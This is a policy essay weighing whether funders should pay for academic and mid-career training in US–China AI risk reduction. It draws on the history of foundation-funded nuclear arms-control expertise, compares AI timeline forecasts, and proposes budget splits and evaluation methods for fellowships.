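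A team can supply the deeper skills. Four people might be enough for most projects: an engineer, a China specialist, a lawyer or economist, and a former official. At least two should read Chinese well, so they can catch each other's mistakes. A study of verification may need a second engineer to try to defeat the first one's design, while a study of incident channels might need only a part-time engineer.

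Team members also need to know something about each other's fields. If the lawyer drafts a rule like the November one, with a limit in units of processing performance, the engineer has to explain how few chips that limit allows, and the lawyer has to know enough to ask. If the members can't follow each other's work, their report will be four separate opinions. PhD students are at some risk of not learning enough about other fields, since a thesis normally has one author and a supervisor in one department. A second supervisor from another field and one co-written paper would help.

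### What existing programmes leave out

None of the AI fellowships above advertises Chinese lessons, although many of the jobs they lead to require Chinese. FLI could have filled part of this gap cheaply by funding a year of language study before the PhD, which would add $40,000 at its stipend rate, plus course fees. This would be a simple change if the programme reopens.

Practice with officials is also scarce. GovAI's Washington fellows may share an office with government staff, and British policy fellows can spend a year with a host. But none of the programmes advertises a regular crisis exercise in which American and Chinese participants exchange AI alerts. Schwarzman College, which already brings young Americans and Chinese together for a year, could run such an exercise over a weekend, using invented incidents and public information.

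Universities give little attention to export controls as a combined subject. A student can take trade law, economics and computer engineering in separate faculties, but nobody checks whether they can apply all three to one rule. The November chip rule is still open for comment, so a seminar in early January could have students write a real comment on it.

People who need more than an introduction also have few options longer than three months but shorter than a PhD. The Belfer fellowship helps people already well into academic research. MATS offers a longer residency, with up to 30 places a year, and its next group starts in early 2027. Those places are for AI safety in general, so applicants who want to work on US–China issues compete with applicants from every other topic. An official or engineer who wants to change fields could benefit from a one-year course with Chinese classes, two crisis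 exercises and a team project, but no such course seems to exist.

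## Whether dedicated academic training is worth funding

A one-year course like that would need someone to pay for it, and so would more doctorates. The case for paying a university to train people in US–China AI risk reduction rests on four premises:

1. The problem matters. An accident, a misreading or a misuse of AI could badly hurt both countries, and arrangements between them could make that less likely.
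2. Trained people are scarce.
3. Training produces knowledge that officials can use, or officials who know how to use it.
4. Universities do this better than the alternatives would for the same money.

All four claims must hold for dedicated training to be worth funding. The incidents of 2026 support the first, and the second is probably true, even though the usual estimate of about 100 full-time people is weak. The other two are harder to test because the first US–China fellows of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) only started in 2025. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where American foundations funded universities for decades to build a field.

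### What the foundations paid for

In the early 1970s, Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament, worried that the wartime generation of arms-control experts would retire without successors. McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, shared this worry. Bundy was a former Harvard dean and had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, so Harvard needed little time to prepare its application to the foundation.

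In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million, about $33 million in today's money, for research and teaching on arms control. Harvard received about $3 million and Cornell $400,000 over five years. Stanford, MIT and an institute in Geneva also received grants. In 1977 Ford gave Harvard another $4 million to create a permanent centre, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. A dean quoted in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* said the endowment would free the researchers from "job shop" studies for the government and from depending on yearly grants. The centre, now called the Belfer Center, had 11 fellows in its first year and more than 400 over its first quarter-century.

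The MacArthur Foundation became the largest private funder in the 1980s. Its peace and security programme awarded $133 million to 655 people and institutions in its first seven years, an average of about $200,000 each. MacArthur also paid for fellowships that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) ran from 1985. The fellowships supported doctoral students and recent graduates for two years, on condition that they spent part of the time learning a field other than their own. A physicist might study Chinese politics, or a historian might learn how missiles work. No current AI fellowship appears to have this condition, although it suits a subject that requires knowledge of Chinese, computing and policy.

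The MacArthur Foundation even funded training with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It gave Tufts University $90,958 in 1987 for a joint course with Moscow State University on the history of the nuclear arms race, and $75,000 in 1988 for a televised course with graduate students in Moscow, according to its *Tufts University, Nuclear Age History and Humanities Center*. The course material was mostly history, which neither government needed to protect.

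Other programmes have recorded how many fellowships they awarded but much less about what the fellows did afterwards. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) awarded 427 doctoral fellowships from 1988 onwards and says many recipients have had distinguished careers. The Scoville Fellowship, which places recent graduates with peace and security groups in Washington, has made 222 awards. Of its current and former fellows, 129 have earned a master's, law degree or doctorate. Many fellows were hired by their host organisations. The fellowship's *Post Fellowship Careers* lists a senior official at the US nuclear security agency and several professors, but it includes only selected fellows, so it doesn't show what happened to a typical one.

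These records show that funding can produce people with suitable jobs, but not how many of them would have found similar jobs anyway, because none of the programmes seems to have published a comparison with the applicants it rejected.

Money from foundations also proved unreliable. When the Cold War ended, Ford turned to social justice and education, and several other large foundations lost interest in security. Cornell had promised in 1978 to supplement its Ford endowment with at least $30,000 a year, rising over time, but it never did, and Ford did not enforce the promise. MIT Security Studies Program's *Early Warning* (2025) reported that the Stanton Foundation, a newer funder of nuclear research, was closing after 15 years of fellowships. Government funding has been no more reliable. The second Trump administration dismissed most of USIP's staff in March 2025 and ended Minerva, the Pentagon's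 programme for university social science.

### Did the experts change policy?

The best-known study of the question is Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which examines the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Adler describes the American specialists behind the idea as an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

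Their theory was that if one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival will build more missiles to get through. A partial defence is especially dangerous, because it works best against the few missiles that survive a surprise attack and so makes striking first more attractive. Both countries are therefore safer if both stay vulnerable.

No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models instead of experience. According to Adler, the American government chose the specialists' ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. The order of events fits his account. When President Johnson and his defence secretary put the argument against missile defences to Premier Kosygin in June 1967, he rejected it and said that defences saved lives, but his government signed the treaty five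 years later.

That is good evidence about where the idea came from, but weaker evidence that the experts caused the treaty. Missile defences were also expensive and didn't work well, and in 1969 the US Senate split evenly over whether to build one. Leaders on both sides might have agreed to limits for those reasons and used the theory to justify the limits.

Three other cases have the same problem to different degrees:

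| Episode | Evidence that experts changed policy | Evidence that they may only have been present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet pause in nuclear testing, 1985–87 | In 1986 Soviet scientists got American seismologists permission to set up instruments near the main test site | Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to slow the arms race, and he chose which scientists to listen to |
| US money to secure Soviet weapons, 1991 | Harvard researchers briefed two senators on 19 November, and the Senate approved the money six days later | One of the senators had proposed help for the Soviet Union earlier that month |
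| China signs the nuclear test ban, 1996 | Chinese weapons scientists advised the delegation | China had just finished a series of tests, and a refusal would have isolated it |

The seismologists have the strongest claim. Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether the Soviet Union would allow foreign instruments on its territory, and a private group of scientists showed that it would. Even so, the United States continued nuclear testing until 1992.

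The Soviet case also shows why access matters more than numbers in a centralised state. A scientist who could reach Gorbachev might change policy within weeks, while one who couldn't had few other ways to influence it. American experts had more options, including Congress, the press and several agencies, but each of these could also block them. China's system is closer to the Soviet one, so five Chinese researchers whom senior officials trust might achieve more than 50 who only publish.

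China's arms-control community grew quickly from a very small base. China joined the main UN disarmament talks only in 1980, and its Foreign Ministry set up a separate arms-control department in 1997. Some of the growth came through American universities. Li Bin, a physicist from a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, held an SSRC–MacArthur fellowship at MIT and Princeton, joined China's test-ban delegation in 1996 and later taught arms control at Tsinghua. He is only one example, but his career is close to what a supporter of academic training would hope for.

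Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 1996 that most of the change in Chinese arms-control policy had looked like adaptation, meaning new tactics for the same goals, rather than a change in leaders' beliefs. He later argued that China's support for the test ban was hard to explain by military interest alone. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the treaty locked in an American advantage in test data. Johnston's main explanation was that Chinese leaders cared about their country's image. On that account, the experts mattered mostly because they could tell Beijing what the treaty required and how a refusal would look.

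Early success may not last either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis at American University, examines the scientists and strategists behind three kinds of US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. Many of those initiatives later faltered.

A more awkward problem for anyone who uses the 1972 treaty to argue for fellowships is that the two governments signed it in May of that year, ten months before Ford's board approved the money for university centres. The people Adler studied had mostly come from wartime weapons laboratories, summer projects for the military and the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the Air Force. They were physicists, economists and mathematicians who took up arms control in mid-career. Ford had paid for a Harvard–MIT study group in the early 1960s, but nobody had trained these people in arms control as students.

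Nuclear history therefore supports investing in experts more clearly than investing in doctorates. The 1991 case is the best argument for funding the centres themselves. Ford's money had kept a team together at Harvard for 18 years, which short fellowships could not have done, so when the Soviet Union fell apart, the team could produce a detailed study within months.

The AI field also lacks the shared causal theory that the nuclear experts had. Adler's community was a coalition of factions, but its members agreed on a theory that a president could understand in ten minutes. Researchers on US–China AI risk don't yet agree on whether the main danger is an accident, a misreading, misuse or the race itself. More training may produce such a theory, but it could also produce better-informed disagreement. The nuclear field had that too, since a rival school of expert strategists thought a nuclear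 war could be fought and won.

### Universities and the alternatives

A funder that accepts the third premise could still give the money to think tanks, government training schools or companies. Institutions outside universities can do very well, as RAND did. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there in the 1950s changed how the Air Force thought about protecting its bombers, and the staff worked across disciplines in a way that university departments found difficult.

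Universities have three advantages for US–China work. They can teach students Chinese over several years, they can admit Chinese nationals who could not get jobs at RAND or the Pentagon, and their researchers can publish findings that embarrass a government. Think tanks work faster and are closer to officials. An engineering company or laboratory may be the best place to work on verification equipment, because the field still lacks a working device.

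| Work needed | Best place to train | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An incident form within six months | Think tank or short fellowship | Officials need it soon, and the evidence is public |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring equipment | Engineering department with a company or laboratory | Students need hardware and people trying to break it |
| Reading Chinese policy and interviewing officials | University | It takes years of language study and trusted contacts |
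| Negotiating an agreement | Government, after mid-career training | Only officials can practise the real job |

Universities are clearly the best place to train people for one of these four kinds of work, and they share the lead in another. The fourth premise is therefore too broad. A safer claim is that universities are the best place to train China specialists and some of the engineers, and that other training should happen elsewhere or last less than a year.

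Funders must also decide whether to fund people or institutions first. In area studies, the academic study of world regions, Ford began with people. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, it provided $35 million in fellowships over about 25 years and added grants to institutions from 1960, starting with $15 million, once there were experts to staff them. In arms control, Ford funded centres almost from the beginning, which worked because there were already enough senior people to run them. US–China AI risk reduction is more like early area studies. Few professors could supervise a thesis on an incident channel, so a large new centre might struggle to find a director. For that reason, it was sensible for FLI to fund individuals wherever they could find a supervisor.

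### Objections to academic training

There may be too few academic posts for the graduates. Suppose the field had 20 permanent professorships worldwide, each held for 25 years. Fewer than one would open in an average year, so a programme that produced five PhD graduates a year would have about six candidates for each post. In 2002, MacArthur paid universities to create posts if they promised to keep them going. Cornell created a new post, but many of the other universities used the money for posts they already had.

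The usual suggestion that most graduates go into government, think tanks or companies is reasonable, since US federal agencies report trouble finding people who know China, and 80,000 Hours considers China expertise a good fallback even for someone who leaves AI. But Chinese graduates can't take most American government jobs, and Americans can't take Chinese ones. If nearly all graduates leave universities, a five-year thesis is also an expensive way to prepare them. A programme could therefore require each student to spend six months in a policy job before the third year, when it is still fairly easy to change course.

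Funders can also shape conclusions, and they rarely need to ask for a particular answer. In 2015, two researchers asked the MacArthur Foundation to continue funding their work on nuclear disarmament. Its staff told them to change the subject to nuclear stability at low numbers, so the grant could support research on a world with fewer nuclear weapons but not on one without any. Pentagon funding came with different constraints. After WikiLeaks published secret files in 2010, a political scientist with a grant from the Pentagon's Minerva program lost access to declassified data for nearly a year.

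The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also has strong views. It considers it a "net negative for humanity" to join a company that races to build advanced AI and doesn't push for binding rules, and its technical fellows have to confirm that they know this. The US–China terms don't include this requirement, but a student who concluded that racing China was the safest policy might wonder whether the grant would be renewed. It is also easier to propose research to FLI on whether global governance can reduce racing than on whether export controls can.

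FLI could answer that it discloses its views, which is better than hiding them. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation once asked a scholar not to mention that it had paid for his book. A better safeguard is to have several funders with different politics and to let the university choose the students. An endowment is the strongest safeguard, since the funder can no longer influence conclusions by withholding next year's money. But the funder may also lose its power to hold the university to anything else it agreed to, as Cornell's broken promise shows.

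The most discouraging objection is that governments may ignore the work. MacArthur spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 on grants meant to reduce nuclear danger. Its own evaluation found that the number of weapons had hardly changed and that the system of nuclear agreements was weaker than when the grants began. The grants may have slowed the decline, but nobody can show that they did.

Officials can also use research for a purpose its author didn't intend. The same Minerva grant-holder found that after airstrikes in Afghanistan, insurgents attacked more often near the places bombed. Some of his listeners were delighted, because the attacks were so predictable that the Air Force could use his model to find targets. They offered him newer data if he would run the model for them, and he declined. Research on how China would respond to an AI incident could be misused in a similar way.

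Governments are less likely to ignore an answer to a question they have already asked. The US and Chinese governments have promised an incident channel but have published no threshold for using it, so officials have an obvious reason to read a tested proposal for one, but not a thesis on the general conditions for cooperation between great powers. This is a reason to choose some thesis topics with officials, but not all, because officials can miss important questions. In 1985, few of them were asking what would happen to Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke up.

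Contact with Chinese researchers may help a rival. A student who spends a year in Beijing explaining how American laboratories test their models could teach something useful, and an intelligence service might try to recruit that student. 80,000 Hours also warns that someone who helps bring about a useful compromise may make a harmful use of AI easier. However, Ding's work suggests that officials share safety methods more readily when scientists on both sides already know each other.

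This risk depends mostly on the topic. Crisis history, public documents and reporting formats involve almost nothing secret, which is why Tufts and Moscow State could teach the arms race together in 1987. Tests for biological weapons or unreleased models can involve secrets, so a programme with Chinese students should leave them out. It can then admit those students without treating each one as a suspect, which also makes good ones more likely to apply.

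### How the best mix depends on the forecast

A five-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2027 ends in 2032. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and forecasters' estimates differ by more than 20 years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to surpass the best human researchers very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

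The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel, reports much later dates. The panel forecast when an AI system would beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

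The two groups forecast different events. A company could replace its own researchers years before AI could do every office job cheaply, so some of the gap comes from the definitions. The estimated chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is closer to the panel's question, and the disagreement is still very large on that comparison.

Both forecasts have weaknesses. The early one relies most on a study of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, and it guessed that about 80% of the extra speed now came from AI. That makes AI's own contribution about 1.7 times the old pace:

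1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). At 1.1, the same calculation gives only 1.08, which would hardly justify a new forecast. METR also removed from the public version the evidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They deserve credit for checking. The November evidence suggests that AI's contribution to research is now ahead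 of the scenario.

The panel's forecast closed on 11 May 2026, six months before METR's report came out. One of its shorter-term predictions already looked slow before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open. Other people have since brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (here AI far beyond human ability) by 2030, though he also describes many sceptics. The panel would probably give earlier dates if it answered again today, but it is hard to say how much earlier.

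The table shows how many working years each kind of training leaves before a decisive date, if it starts in 2027:

| Training | Ready | Before end of 2027 | Before mid-2030 | Before mid-2039 | Before mid-2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-month fellowship | Mid-2027 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 23 |
| One-year mid-career course | Mid-2028 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Doctorate | Mid-2032 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 18 |

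Doctoral students can do useful work before they graduate, so the zeros slightly understate their output. But in the first two years, few theses contain anything an official could use.

Most people who do a short fellowship won't stay in the field, although short fellowships look better on every measure. Ten fellowships cost about as much in stipends as one doctorate. If one in ten fellows stays, and 60% of those who finish a doctorate do, ten fellowships give 12 working years before a decisive year of 2039, and one doctorate gives 0.6 × 7, or about 4. The doctorate is then the better use of the money only if a year of its graduate's work is worth roughly three times a year of a former fellow's. If the decisive year is 2050, twice as much is enough. That difference is plausible for a graduate who reads Chinese documents fluently and has contacts in Beijing, and much less so for one who drafts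 reporting forms.

The retention rates are guesses, but the comparison suggests quite different budgets:

| Share of a training budget | If decisions come in 2027–28 | If decisions come around 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorates | 10%, for students already close to finishing | 50%, with language study first |
| Short fellowships | 30%, on questions the negotiators face now | 20%, mainly to find good doctoral students |
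| Mid-career training | 60%, in weeks and not a year | 30%, including one-year courses |

Under the early forecast, the best candidates already have most of the skills. An arms-control negotiator could learn enough about compute in a month to be useful, and an AI engineer who grew up speaking Chinese could learn crisis history about as quickly. One model is the Council on Foreign Relations' fellowships, which have moved people between research and foreign policy since 1967. The 2026–27 class includes a former government specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy.

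If the later forecast is right, the shortage in the 2030s of people who know China becomes the bigger problem, and only long training can fix it. Posts and centres are also worth funding, because they would have time to train a second generation. Stanford's arms-control centre, CISAC, still has a MacArthur-supported nuclear fellowship in 2026–27, more than 50 years after the Ford Foundation's first grants to the field.

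A short timeline doesn't make doctorates worthless, however. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments did that in 2028, the agreement would need inspectors, analysts and interpreters for years, and someone who finished a doctorate in 2032 would be in time to help. A doctorate is close to useless only if AI development continues rapidly without an agreement, or if AI does the research and both governments trust it enough to act on the results.

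A funder who can't choose between the forecasts should probably start with mid-career training, which does reasonably well under both. The funder could then support doctorates in stages, with a master's degree after two years for anyone who wants to leave. The two-year mark would also be a natural time to revisit the forecasts.

### How to tell whether a programme works

The results FLI lists publicly for its technical fellowships are academic papers. Papers are easy to count, but a programme could produce many that no official reads. MacArthur's evaluation had the opposite problem, because it used the number of nuclear weapons in the world, which depends on so many things that no grant programme could be expected to change it.

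Better measures lie somewhere between the two, and they change as the fellows get older:

| After | What to measure | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | Chinese test scores, and the quality of one practical product, such as an inspection plan or an alert form | Former officials from both countries grade the products without knowing who wrote them |
| Five years | Share still working on the problem, and proposals that officials have tested or used | Interviews, and comparison of drafts with later official texts |
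| Ten years | Share in posts with some authority, and measures that governments adopted and kept | The paper trail from the fellow's work to the decision, including other explanations |

For the last row, evaluators can ask the questions that the nuclear cases leave unanswered: whether the fellow proposed the measure before officials did, whether officials held a different view at the time, and whether anything else changed that would explain the decision. A fellow's presence at the meeting is not good evidence of influence, but it is fairly good evidence if the fellow's draft form has a field for "method of entry, withheld until repair" and the governments' form later has the same field.

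Finding out what the fellows would have done without the money requires a comparison group, and the shortlist is a good source for one. FLI already refunds shortlisted applicants' fees, so it presumably has their names and could ask permission to contact them each year. Larger programmes have more applicants to draw on. Minerva Research Initiative (2021) reported more than 115 applicants for one year's dissertation fellowships with USIP, and the unsuccessful ones could have formed a comparison group at little cost.

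Shortlisted applicants who missed out may have been slightly weaker than those who were funded, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. The fairest solution is a lottery. The panel first funds the applicants it is sure about, then draws lots among those it can't separate, and the evaluation compares only applicants in the draw. Some of those who lose the draw will find money elsewhere, so evaluators should also record who paid for their training. If most of them do equally well with other funding, the programme wasn't needed.

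The result can be put as a cost per additional researcher:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share of fellows in the field − share of the comparison group in the field)

Suppose a doctorate costs $290,000, and after ten years 60% of the fellows work in the field, compared with 40% of those who weren't funded. The funding then adds one researcher for every five fellows, so each additional researcher costs $1.45 million, which may still be good value.

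Small numbers are the main obstacle. With 20 fellows and 20 unfunded applicants, a gap of 50% to 25% would have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. About 55 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. FLI's US–China programme has only five fellows. No single funder is likely to reach 55 soon, but several could agree to ask the same questions and pool their results. Until then, the graded products at two years will be more informative than career statistics, because each fellow can produce several and graders can compare them directly.

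Funders should also decide in advance what would make them stop. One reasonable rule is to stop funding new doctorates if, after five years, fellows are no more likely than the comparison group to be working on the problem and no official can name a useful proposal from them. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, five years is too long to wait, and funders would have to decide using the two-year results.
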